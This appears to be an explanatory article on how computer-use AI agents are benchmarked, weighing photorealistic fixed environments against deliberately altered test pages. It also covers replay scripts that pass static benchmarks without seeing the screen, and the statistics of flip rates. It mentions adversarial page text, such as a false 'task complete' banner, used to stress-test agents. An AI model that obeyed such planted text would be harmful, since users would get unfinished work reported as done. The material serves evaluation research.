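# Diagnostic coverage versus photorealism in synthetic tests of AI agents

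## Screen-operating agents and the tests built for them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a screen or web page and clicking, typing and scrolling. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "file this expense claim", and the model uses the same menus and forms a person would. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such agents, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

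In 2025 and 2026 several research groups began altering the test pages. They reorder buttons, shrink text and restyle whole pages, then check whether the agent still completes its task. Some of these changes produce screens that no real product would show, and it is not obvious what a failure on such a screen implies about the agent.

### How an agent works a screen

OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a five-step loop. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions. The program carries them out in order in a browser or a virtual machine, then sends back a screenshot. This repeats until the model stops returning actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent manual for the Claude models, describes the same cycle. It represents the location of a click as a pair of numbers, so [640, 60] means 640 pixels from the left edge of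 the screenshot and 60 from the top.

Besides screenshots, a model can work from a browser's accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's links, buttons and fields that exists mainly for screen readers. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, every item in the outline has a label such as "ref_3", and the model can request a click on the label instead of a coordinate. The label still works after the layout shifts, when the old coordinate may point at empty space. Graphics drawn on a canvas, embedded video and frames from other sites often have no useful entry in the outline, so the model has to use the screenshot for them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several platforms, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because every platform can supply them, while accessibility data may be incomplete or missing. The choice of input matters when testing altered pages, because a new colour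 scheme changes the screenshot but may leave the outline untouched.

At every step the agent has to find the screen element that an instruction refers to, which researchers call grounding. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, separates grounding errors from bad planning, misreading the state of the page (such as taking a closed menu for an open one) and overlooking operations that the screen does not display. It counts a failure as a grounding error only when the model has the correct target and type of action but the click misses. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, use the term more broadly to include clicks on the wrong element, as when a model mistakes the formula bar of an online spreadsheet for the browser's search bar, both of which are white rectangles near the top of the screen. The broader sense suits altered pages better, since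 restyling or moving a button can cause either kind of error.

### What one wrong click does

Suppose an agent has that spreadsheet open in a browser and must look up a supplier's phone number on the web, then enter it in the sheet. It sends three actions together: click the search bar, type the supplier's name, and press Enter. The click lands in the formula bar instead. Anthropic points out that in batches of this kind, typed text goes into whatever the preceding click focused, so the supplier's name overwrites the contents of the selected cell and no search takes place. The program running the actions has no error to report, because a click did happen.

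The agent still needs the phone number, and now it must also restore the old cell contents, which it may never have read. If it doesn't notice the mistake, it will look for search results on a page that has none, or finish the job and hand over a sheet with a damaged cell. Anthropic's manual warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to inspect a screenshot after each step.

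Case studies in *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, show this sort of decline, in which an agent selects a wrong element or misreads a page early on, the errors accumulate, and the task fails. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. They had experts mark the step where each failed run went wrong, then replayed the run through that step. A model took over either immediately or after one, three or five more steps of the failed run. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over five steps later. GPT 5.1 did worse at every delay, falling from 23.4% to 11.2%. These averages cover all kinds of mistakes. Low-level execution slips, such as missed clicks, were easier to recover from than planning mistakes, so the chance of recovering from a single bad click is probably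 higher than the averages suggest.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) pushed agents off course in the middle of tasks they could otherwise complete, and found that the agents seldom returned to a good state unprompted. When a dedicated recovery policy received the earlier state as its explicit goal, the recovery success rate rose more than tenfold, so agents seem able to recover but not in the habit of doing so.

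A fair objection to emphasizing grounding is that it was not what held back the best agents on long tasks with ordinary-looking pages. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 office and professional tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a person. The strongest agents tested in June 2026 mostly had no trouble with basic control of the interface, but they dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed messages that arrived mid-task and skipped the final check. They also devoted under 7% of their effort to detecting and repairing their own errors, so even rare slips may go unrepaired. These results don't show whether the agents' grounding would hold up on odd-looking pages. GUI-Perturbed does not settle that either, because Wang and colleagues tested three open models of modest size and no leading commercial agent.

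### Fixed copies, live sites and altered pages

The simplest fixed environment is a saved screenshot with one instruction. The model names a point on the screen and succeeds if the point falls inside the right box. More elaborate environments are working replicas of websites, hosted on the researchers' own servers. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 such replicas, including email, banking and team chat. The stated reasons are that live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and build up histories that nobody can reproduce. On a replica, the researchers control everything, including the starting data in the accounts, and every agent sees exactly the same page.

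Wang and colleagues argue that a test on a fixed screenshot can't distinguish a model that has memorised where elements usually sit from one that understands the layout, because both click in the right place.

Live tests, such as the benchmark Online-Mind2Web, send the agent to real websites, so the realism of the pages is not in dispute. However, the researcher controls little besides the task. If an agent succeeds at a shop's site on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the cause could be that the shop moved its checkout button, but it could also be a slow server, a new banner or a different price. Wang and colleagues complain that although live sites vary a lot, no one can trace a failure to a particular difference.

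Researchers deliberately alter pages to try to get both variation and control. They start from a fixed copy and introduce a perturbation, which is a change to a page or an instruction that leaves the task and its correct outcome the same. Wang and colleagues began with archived web pages and borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers randomise the look of a simulator so that the robot learns to ignore it. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead generated ten working websites. They ran 149 tasks on a clean version of the sites and again on six perturbed versions, with changes such as tilted and displaced elements, pop-ups, and buttons that respond only to a double click.

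A paired test runs the same task with and without one change, so that a difference in outcome can be traced to the change. If an agent books a flight on the clean page but fails on a page where only the button colours differ, colour is the likely cause. Ruling out chance takes many pairs, because an agent's results can vary even when nothing changes. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated runs of identical tasks gave substantially different results.

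Altering a page removes any guarantee that it resembles one a user will encounter. Users already encounter live sites, and a replica mostly resembles the site it copies.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

Researchers use "realistic" for at least three properties of a test, and a page can have one of them without the others.

Photorealism is how closely a test screen resembles a real product's screen. A replica of a bank's website with proper menus, fonts and account tables is more photorealistic than a mock-up in grey boxes, even if every button in the mock-up works.

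A test condition is plausible if it occurs in real use, however it looks. A shop page whose stylesheet failed to load is a long column of blue links and unaligned boxes that no designer approved, but people on bad connections see such pages all the time. *StressWeb* includes the opposite case, pages that look exactly like the clean ones but have certain buttons that need a double click, with no indication on the page. Web buttons that silently ignore single clicks must be quite rare, though real sites do break conventions, as Bai and colleagues argue in defense of the test.

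A test is representative if its conditions occur as often in the test as they do in real use. One of the changes in GUI-Perturbed shrinks the page to 70% zoom. This condition is plausible, because anyone can do it in a browser with two keystrokes, and photorealistic, because the result is the real page at a smaller size. But it accounts for a quarter of the test's screenshots, and it is very unlikely that people do a quarter of their browsing at 70% zoom.

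Another change in the same set shuffles the order of elements and applies a randomly chosen design style, such as neobrutalism (thick black outlines and flat, loud colours) or glassmorphism (translucent panels like frosted glass). Some of the results could pass for an ambitious redesign, but a page with shuffled buttons in clashing styles may be neither plausible nor photorealistic.

### Two questions, and the dispute

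How much this matters depends on whether the tester wants to know if a weakness exists or how often the agent will fail in use.

An agent might find the Submit button by clicking whatever is green, which works on most pages. Suppose a researcher makes Submit grey and Cancel green on a few hundred pages where the agent used to click correctly, and the agent starts clicking Cancel. This is good evidence that the agent's choice of button depends on colour, at least on those pages. It doesn't show how often the problem will hurt a user, because that depends on how many pages with a misleading green button the user encounters at work, and the researcher created these ones for the test. An agent could fail on 40% of the recoloured pages and still get through a year of office work without one such error, while another that fails on only 5% of pages at 70% zoom could cause trouble every day because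 its user keeps the browser at that setting.

Estimating failures in use therefore requires either a representative test or an operational profile, which lists the conditions met in real use and how often each occurs, but showing that a weakness exists requires neither. Whether the test conditions need to be plausible is less clear. There seems little reason to spend money fixing a weakness that appears only under conditions that never occur. But an implausible page is a good way to find a reliance on colour if that reliance also causes occasional errors on ordinary pages, where they are harder to spot and explain.

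In their limitations section, Wang and colleagues concede that some of their perturbations yield screens no production website would generate, but say they "prioritize diagnostic coverage over photo-realism". Diagnostic coverage here means the range of possible weaknesses that a test set can expose and tell apart. In functional-safety engineering, the term has an older meaning, the share of dangerous faults that a system's built-in checks detect. Wang and colleagues argue that if a perturbation exposes a model's reliance on colour, the finding is informative whether or not any site uses those colours. They did discard pages that looked extremely unrealistic during manual review.

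Other test builders give realism more weight or acknowledge the limits of synthetic tests. The *OSWorld 2.0* team collected or adapted its input files from real materials where it could, and used AI-generated task proposals only for ideas, partly because they came with unrealistic files. The team cared more about the content of tasks than the look of pages, so this is a difference in priorities and not quite a contradiction. Bai and colleagues call their own perturbations controlled abstractions and accept that real sites may behave in more complex ways.

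The defence in GUI-Perturbed is reasonable if the question is only whether the weakness exists. But Wang and colleagues also draw conclusions about real use. They point out that websites constantly change their designs and test new layouts, and they warn that an agent built on fixed visual habits could break at the next redesign. A failure on a bizarre page supports that warning only if it comes from a habit that the model also relies on when pages look normal. The model could instead have failed because the screen was unlike anything in its training. The limitations section contains no argument for one explanation over the other.

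## What realistic but fixed test environments miss

Anyone who distrusts odd-looking test pages can instead run agents on real software and leave its appearance alone. OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, does this with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Every run of a task starts from the same saved virtual machine state, with the same files in the same folders. MobileWorld does much the same for phones, with 201 tasks in working Android apps. The screens in both are about as realistic as test screens can be.

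### Replaying clicks without looking

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) checked whether a good score on such benchmarks requires looking at the screen. They ran a leading model on each task, recorded its clicks, taps and keystrokes, and kept a recording of a successful run where there was one. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the recorded actions in the same order, without receiving any screenshots.

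| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script leads the models on OSWorld by half a percentage point, or about two tasks. D'Oro and colleagues describe the script as outperforming the models, but it would be fairer to call the OSWorld result a tie. The lead on MobileWorld is bigger but is based on fewer than half of the tasks, because the team left out 105 that needed outside services or ran on unstable or broken parts of the benchmark. Even a tie is a bad result for these tests, because a script that never receives a screenshot should have scored close to zero if they required an agent to read the screen.

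DigiWorld is the team's own benchmark, with 15 Android apps, including email, banking and food delivery. Each app has about ten sets of account data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. The details of the request also vary, so the agent may have to send $50 to Alice in one run and $200 to Bob in another. Automatic checks remove combinations in which the task is impossible or already done, leaving more than 3.2 million. The script's few successes came from simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the button is in the same place in every version.

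The script doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised OSWorld, because it replayed a task the model had already completed, presumably by looking at the screen. But in a fixed environment the right clicks may come from memory, for example from training data, which is the problem Wang and colleagues see in fixed screenshots. D'Oro and colleagues go further and conclude that static benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence. This is true of their script, but they don't show that it is true of the models, and they grant that the tasks themselves test real capabilities.

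The collapse on DigiWorld is also weaker evidence about appearance than it might seem. The script fails when the recipient or the starting screen changes, because it then types the wrong name or taps a button that isn't there. If only the colours changed, it would still tap the right coordinates and pass. So a benchmark can defeat memorised clicks by varying its data and layout alone, though varying the colours might still expose an agent's reliance on them.

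OSWorld scores have risen since the spring of 2026. In August, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a collection of official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of the same 369 tasks. Correcting faulty tasks doesn't remove the ambiguity if each task still starts from a single fixed state.

### Why the script scores so well

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p, and researchers record k independent attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. One recorded success is enough for the script to pass the task, because the benchmark always resets to the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way. The script therefore passes with this probability, and its expected score is the average of this probability over all the tasks.

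Researchers call this average pass@k, the expected share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts.

An agent that completes one benchmark task 90% of the time and another 30% of the time has a true mean success rate of 0.60. A script that replays the agent's successes from three recorded attempts at each task passes the first with probability 1 − 0.1^3 = 0.999 and the second with probability 1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657, for an average of 0.83. With ten attempts at each task, the average rises to 0.99. Most of the gain comes from the task that the agent usually fails.

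The script's expected score can't be lower than the agent's own, because a failure probability lies between 0 and 1 and raising it to the power k never makes it larger. The script's score approaches 100% as k grows if the agent has some chance of succeeding at every task. The two scores are equal if k is 1, or if the agent always gets the same result on a given task. Either could explain the near tie on OSWorld, although agents there aren't fully consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found, in repeated runs of identical OSWorld tasks, that an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. When k is greater than 1, this inconsistency raises the script's expected score above the agent's.

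Longer tasks don't solve the problem by themselves. *OSWorld 2.0* criticises the original OSWorld's tasks as mostly short and narrow, and replaces them with long workflows, but in the proof a task's length matters only through its effect on p, the agent's chance of success on a single attempt. An agent that finishes a long workflow one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one usable recording in ten attempts, and replaying that recording will work if the environment resets to exactly the same state and behaves the same way.

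D'Oro and colleagues also use the proof to argue against the habit of reporting pass@k for computer-use agents. The measure comes from tests of code-writing models, where it makes sense because a programmer can generate ten candidate programs, run the tests and keep one that passes, and the other nine do no harm. But if an agent pays the wrong person, a correct second attempt doesn't bring the money back, so users mostly care whether the first attempt works.

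Researchers who built game-playing programs had met the same problem years earlier. In nearly all the games in the *Arcade Learning Environment*, a collection of emulated Atari games, the same moves always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes how an algorithm called the Brute exploited this by following the best sequence of moves it had found, with an occasional random move to search for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The remedy was "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous move instead of making the new one. In a test of this change on five games, only the Brute got substantially worse.

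No working Atari console behaves like that, so sticky actions made the environment less faithful to the original machine. But they made it more informative about the players, because the learning methods could adjust to what was happening in the game, unlike a memorised sequence. The designers also required that the change not hurt algorithms that had never relied on the fixed behaviour, so they could attribute the Brute's drop to memorisation.

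### The same tasks in altered apps

The replay script is an extreme case that nobody would deploy. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to actual agents when the apps change. They wrote six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and put the colours, fonts and text of each into an editable settings file. They gave up some realism because a full copy of a real website can take more than 100 gigabytes of memory, and its complexity makes controlled changes difficult. Their own apps need less than 10 megabytes.

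The 15 tasks were easy ones, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. Seven agents attempted them in eight versions of the apps, for a total of more than 10,000 runs. One version was the default. Three changed the appearance, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, or text in Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. The other four changed the content, with German text, very long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner saying that the task is already complete.

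In the best-known result, the mean success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. Those figures exclude the tasks that Kimi-VL failed in every version. Excluding them is reasonable, because a task that an agent always fails can't show any effect of the version, but it raises the absolute numbers. Over all 15 tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. The table gives the unfiltered means for four of the agents.

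| Version of the apps | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | UI-TARS | Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78% | 75% | 41% | 21% |
| *Appearance:* dark theme | 81% | 69% | 5% | 12% |
| Black and white | 82% | 77% | 42% | 29% |
| Brush Script font | 84% | 76% | 43% | 23% |
| *Content:* German | 79% | 82% | 42% | 2% |
| Long descriptions | 82% | 78% | 19% | 12% |
| Misleading descriptions | 79% | 75% | 23% | 7% |
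| Adversarial descriptions | 81% | 75% | 23% | 2% |

Appearance had only one large effect, which was on UI-TARS, an open model specialised for operating screens that works from screenshots alone. With the dark theme, its success rate fell from 41% to 5%, and its average number of repeated action loops rose from 1.2 to 2.2 per run. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the lower contrast may be to blame, but it can't be the only cause, because the effect depended on screen size in another of their experiments. On a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels, UI-TARS did almost as well with the dark theme (61%) as with the default (63%). Its success with the dark theme fell sharply, to 6%, only at 1920 by 1080 pixels, although the colours were the same at both sizes.

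For UI-TARS at least, the change that looks stranger to people was not the harder one. The dark theme severely hurt its performance, even though dark themes are common. Setting the entire to-do app in Brush Script, which would be very odd in a real product, made it no harder for the agent than the default.

Content changes hurt the weaker agents in different ways. German text lowered Kimi-VL's success rate from 21% to 2% but didn't change UI-TARS's. Long, misleading and adversarial descriptions each cut UI-TARS's success rate roughly in half. Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, opened apps irrelevant to the task in 3% of default runs, but in 40% to 45% of runs with long or adversarial text. Combining these results into a single robustness score would be unwise, because a model that can't read German needs different training from one that is misled by a false banner, and neither problem has much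 to do with how a page looks.

The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet barely changed on average, but they changed more on single tasks. For example, GPT-4o forwarded a message in 43% of attempts with the Brush Script font and in none with German text. But the percentages for that task are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so they must come from very few runs.

These two models may also have been steady because both received the accessibility tree, which a dark theme doesn't change, along with the screenshot. When Ullrich and colleagues gave GPT-4o only screenshots in a smaller experiment, it completed 11% of the tasks with both the default and dark themes. That score was so low that the dark theme could hardly reduce it. So we can't tell from these results whether GPT-4o's vision was robust or whether it relied on the accessibility tree.

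### The case for realism as well as variation

D'Oro and colleagues agree that test apps should vary, but they don't accept that the apps may be unrealistic. They set out five requirements under the acronym PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the benchmark checks success against the app's internal data, instead of asking another model to judge screenshots.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps reproduce the look, the behaviour and the functional complexity of real products.
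- **Integrity-checked configurations:** software confirms in advance that every version of a task makes sense.
- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment depends on nothing outside itself and resets exactly.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features, such as data and visual style, change independently of one another.

In one paper's ratings, OSWorld passes on realism but fails on variability. OpenApps gets full marks for variability but only partial marks for realism, because its apps are not copies of real products and lack their depth. According to the paper, toy and synthetic interfaces "lack the ecological validity to predict deployment performance", meaning that results on them don't carry over to real use.

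This is a serious objection to using OpenApps scores as forecasts. A commercial calendar has recurring events, shared calendars, time zones and settings buried several menus deep. Adding an event to a bare calendar doesn't test an agent on any of these, whatever the colour scheme. Ullrich and colleagues accept that their tasks don't represent the complexity or the distribution of real ones. The objection is weaker against a paired test on the same simple app, because both versions lack the same features. The paired test can't show whether the dark theme would also make UI-TARS fail in a richer app, but neither could a fixed copy of that app.

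D'Oro and colleagues claim that realistic apps predict real-world performance better than synthetic ones do, but they offer no experiment that shows this. Their line between realistic and partly realistic is also a matter of judgement, since DigiWorld's 15 apps receive full marks even though they too are hand-built for the benchmark. The realism requirement covers both functional depth and looks, but the argument about deployment seems to depend mainly on depth, so one could accept that argument and still think that photorealism matters little.

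A stronger argument is that fixed environments give a false sense of precision. Repeated runs of one version of a task give a reliable estimate for that version, but users want to know how the agent does across all the versions it may meet. In a simulation based on DigiWorld results, 95% confidence intervals that allowed only for chance differences between repeated runs contained the true score 17% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Allowing for differences between versions as well raised this to 56%, and also allowing for the choice of tasks raised it to 95%.

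D'Oro and colleagues measured how much strong models' success rates vary between versions of DigiWorld. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect, as GUI-Perturbed does with much stranger pages, and averaged the absolute differences in success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, all tested in April 2026, the averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.21, depending on the model and on what changed. Claude's average was 0.19 for the details of the request, 0.17 for the account data, 0.16 for the theme and 0.14 for the starting screen.

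Some of the average 16-percentage-point change in Claude's success rate under a new theme could be luck, because the average ignores the direction of each change and so random differences don't cancel out. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of success under every theme and researchers run it three times under each of two themes, the average gap between the two success rates is 0.31, even though the theme has no effect. D'Oro and colleagues recognise this problem. In data with three runs per configuration, success rates for the same task had a standard deviation of about 0.19 between configurations, which they estimate is about 0.05 after correcting for luck. Measuring such small effects well would require more runs. The evidence that appearance matters a great deal is therefore rather weak for the strongest models in either Meta study, but much better for small open models such as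 UI-TARS.

### Live websites

Live websites seem to offer realism and variation that no one has to design. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, the best-known test on live websites, with 300 tasks on 136 sites.

Xue and colleagues had first examined WebVoyager, an older benchmark that also uses live sites and on which several companies had reported success rates near 90%. They built a crude agent that types a query into Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The pages were real, but many of the tasks didn't require an agent to do more than search and read. The same agent solved 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, and only 3% of the hard tasks.

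Live sites change. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded solutions. A replay script would soon stop working under those conditions, and the proof behind it doesn't apply because the starting state is never quite the same twice. The team promises to replace expired tasks with others of similar difficulty.

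The drawback of testing on live websites is that nobody controls what changes. In early 2025, OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 agent 56%, and four other agents about 30% each. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), published that October, reports only 42.3% for the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 ran inside SeeAct, a simple open-source program that passes screenshots and actions between the model and the browser, while Operator was a finished product with its own software. The websites had also had months to change. The scores alone can't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% in SeeAct and 40.0% in a different program, so the surrounding software may account for some of it. By August 2026 the leading agent, Hark, had reached 97.7% according to Yutori, so the 2025 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

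Examining individual failures only partly explains them. Xue and colleagues sorted Operator's errors by hand and attributed 57.7% to filters and sorting and 19.6% to navigation. These labels describe what the agent did wrong, but not why. An agent that ignores a price limit on a shopping site may have forgotten the limit, overlooked a slider in a side panel, or acted before the slider had loaded.

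Settling the question would take a paired test in which only the slider's position changes, because sites that hide their filters differ in many other ways from sites that display them. The shop's owner can run such a test on a live site, but an outside researcher generally can't.

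## How artificial page changes are made and scored

A saved copy of a web page avoids this problem, because anyone with the file can move one slider and leave everything else alone. GUI-Perturbed consists of edited copies of this kind. What readers can conclude from its results about unrealistic pages depends a good deal on how its makers edited the copies and counted failures.

### From a saved page to a test item

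Wang and colleagues started from the recorded tasks in Mind2Web, which come with archive files of the web pages. An archive keeps the page's structure and styling, so they could change a page roughly as a web designer would, instead of distorting a screenshot. For example, if a recorded step is a click on a Submit button, a program turns that step into test items as follows.

It opens the archive in an automated browser and applies one of four variants. The original variant leaves the page unchanged. The style variant injects a randomly chosen design theme and shuffles the page's elements. The zoom variant scales the page to 70%. The smaller-text variant multiplies each font size by 0.8, with a floor of 11 pixels.

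That floor makes the smaller-text variant very mild. Text of 16 pixels shrinks to 12.8, but text of 12 pixels shrinks only to 11, and the procedure as published would enlarge 10-pixel text. The zoom variant shrinks the same 16- and 12-pixel text to 11.2 and 8.4 pixels, and shrinks everything else too. So even if the smaller-text variant does no harm, text size may still matter.

Next, the program finds the Submit button again, since it may have moved, and records its new bounding box, the rectangle that a click has to land in. It then finds the nearest other interactive element, say an Email field just below the button, and notes the direction. This gives a direct instruction that names the button ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational instruction that describes where the same button is ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Last, the program takes the screenshot.

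Relational instructions, unlike direct ones, can make a change in outcome hard to attribute, because the program picks the neighbour after it alters the page. If shuffling has moved the Email field, the instruction has to mention a different landmark. The original item and its restyled partner can then differ in wording as well as appearance, and either difference could have changed the outcome.

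Relational instructions can also be ambiguous, because the element nearest to a target may itself be nearer to something else. The Email field may be the closest element to Submit while another button, above the field and slightly to the left, is closer to the field than Submit is. A person asked to click the button above Email might reasonably choose that other button. Manual review should have caught such cases, but there is no human baseline to confirm that it did.

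In that review, Wang and colleagues kept a step only if all four variants passed five checks:

1. The target's bounding box is correct.
2. The box is centred on the target.
3. The target's text and the surrounding context are realistic.
4. The page is not extremely unrealistic, although slightly covered elements are acceptable.
5. The instruction is unambiguous, with matching text, a matching type of element and no duplicate targets.

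Two of the five checks concern realism, so the test set is more realistic than the paper's defence of unrealistic pages might suggest. It is hard to judge how much more, because the paper doesn't define a cut-off for "extremely unrealistic" or report how many steps failed the review. The review probably also favoured simple pages that survive shuffling, since one bad variant removes the whole step. But removing whole steps ensures that every variant contains exactly the same steps, which a paired test needs.

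### The models and the runs

The finished set has 390 steps, each in four visual variants with two types of instruction, for a total of 3,120 items. Three models attempted every item twice, once with written reasoning before the click and once without, which produced 18,720 clicks. Each item is a single click on a still image, so a failure can't come from bad planning or an earlier mistake in the task.

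All three models have about seven billion parameters and belong to one family. Qwen2.5-VL is the general-purpose base model. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL after further training on about 50 billion tokens (fragments of text or image) of material about screens. GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate clicks. Wang and colleagues chose related models because any difference between them must then come from the later training. But a weakness common to all three may come from their shared origin, so it is weaker evidence about AI models in general than the same weakness in three unrelated models would be.

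### Hits, flips and net change

The hit rate is the share of clicks that land inside the target's box. A click one pixel outside the box counts as a miss, just like a click on the other side of the page.

To measure the effect of a change, Wang and colleagues compared each altered item with its original. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that went from hit to miss, and c the number that went from miss to hit. Then:

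flip rate = (b + c) / n

net change = (b − c) / n

With this order of subtraction, a positive net change means a loss. Three models, two types of instruction and two reasoning modes make 12 configurations. Each configuration has 390 pairs for each kind of change, for a total of 4,680 pairs per kind.

| Change to the page | Worse (b) | Better (c) | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
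| Random style and shuffled elements | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Zooming flipped 726 of 4,680 outcomes (15.5%), 485 in one direction and 241 in the other, for a net change of 244 (5.2%). Restyling changed almost as many outcomes, but it turned nearly as many misses into hits as hits into misses, so the overall hit rate hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues treat the net change as a measure of robustness and the flip rate as a measure of consistency. Users have reason to care about both. If a redesign makes an agent start missing the payment button on a site someone uses every day, an improvement on some other site doesn't help that person.

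However, a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often outcomes flip when nothing changes. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) gives such figures for whole desktop tasks. Across three runs of 361 tasks with no deliberate changes, between 11.8% and 20.4% of the tasks switched between a zero score and a positive one, depending on the model. If a task succeeds with probability p, three independent runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p) and two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is two-thirds as much. The range for pairs of runs is therefore about 8% to 14%, not far below the 15% in GUI-Perturbed.

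A single click on a stored image should vary less than a run in a live desktop session, where clocks, notifications and loading times alter the screenshots and small differences add up over many steps. A model that always gives its most probable answer should in principle click the same spot every time it receives the same image.

The GUI-Perturbed paper lists results for the unmodified UI-TARS-1.5 a second time in an appendix on fine-tuning, probably from a second run. The hit rate on the original pages is 63.3% instead of 63.0%, and there are 238 flips under zoom instead of 248. The totals barely changed, but individual clicks may have varied more, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, as the style results show. Without an item-by-item repeat on unchanged pages, we don't know how much of the 14.9% is due to the restyling. Random flips should affect the net change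 less, because they should go in both directions about equally often.

### Telling harm from luck

Even if a change to the page has no effect, b and c will rarely be exactly equal. McNemar's test, which Wang and colleagues used, is a standard way of checking whether the gap between them is too large to be luck. It ignores all the pairs whose outcome stayed the same. If the change does nothing, each remaining pair is like a coin toss, as likely to have got better as worse. The test statistic is:

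(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the coin is fair, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally call a result above 3.84 significant. Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly stricter to allow for b and c being whole numbers while the 3.84 comes from a smooth curve. With fewer than 25 flips the approximation is poor, so Wang and colleagues calculated the exact coin-toss probability instead.

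Each configuration had its own test of 390 pairs. At a flip rate of 15%, that is about 58 flips. A split of 37 worse to 21 better gives a test statistic of (16 − 1)² / 58 = 3.88, which is just significant, while 36 to 22 gives only 2.91. A net 16 flips for the worse is a loss of 4.1 points, so a test of this size will usually miss a real loss of one or two points. The nonsignificant result for restyling is therefore weak evidence that restyling is harmless.

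Pooling all 4,680 pairs to get a more sensitive test isn't valid, because the formula assumes that the pairs are independent, and these aren't. Every step occurs 12 times in the pool, with the same target and closely related models doing the clicking. If the shuffle happens to put one Submit button next to a lookalike, that single accident can cause up to 12 flips, which the formula counts as 12 separate pieces of evidence. For the style variant, the pooled statistic is (58 − 1)² / 698 = 4.7, which is past the threshold, but it doesn't establish that restyling does significant harm.

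If all 12 results for a step always flipped together, the most extreme form of dependence, there would be only 390 independent pairs, and b and c would be one-twelfth as large. The statistic for restyling would drop from 4.7 to about 0.25. The statistic for zoom would drop from 81 to about 6.2, which is still significant. The true dependence lies between none and this extreme, since the 12 results surely don't always agree. So the apparent harm from restyling depends on the independence assumption, unlike the harm from zooming.

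In the separate tests, zooming had a significant effect in 9 of 12 configurations, restyling in 1 and smaller text in none. The one significant restyling result, for Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions, is weak evidence, because 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time even if restyling had no effect. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), a related benchmark, uses Holm's correction to limit such false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Wang and colleagues report no such correction, but the nine significant results for zooming are far too many to attribute to chance.

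### Zoomed pages and relational instructions

The next table gives the hit rates on the original and zoomed pages, averaged over the runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

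Zooming out made every model worse with both types of instruction. Wang and colleagues write that performance fell most with relational instructions, which is true of GTA1 and Qwen2.5-VL, but UI-TARS-1.5 got slightly worse with direct ones. In a separate write-up, they describe asking UI-TARS-1.5 to click the "View Deal" button for a particular flight. It clicked the right button at normal size, but at 70% zoom it clicked an advertisement that also had a "View Deal" button.

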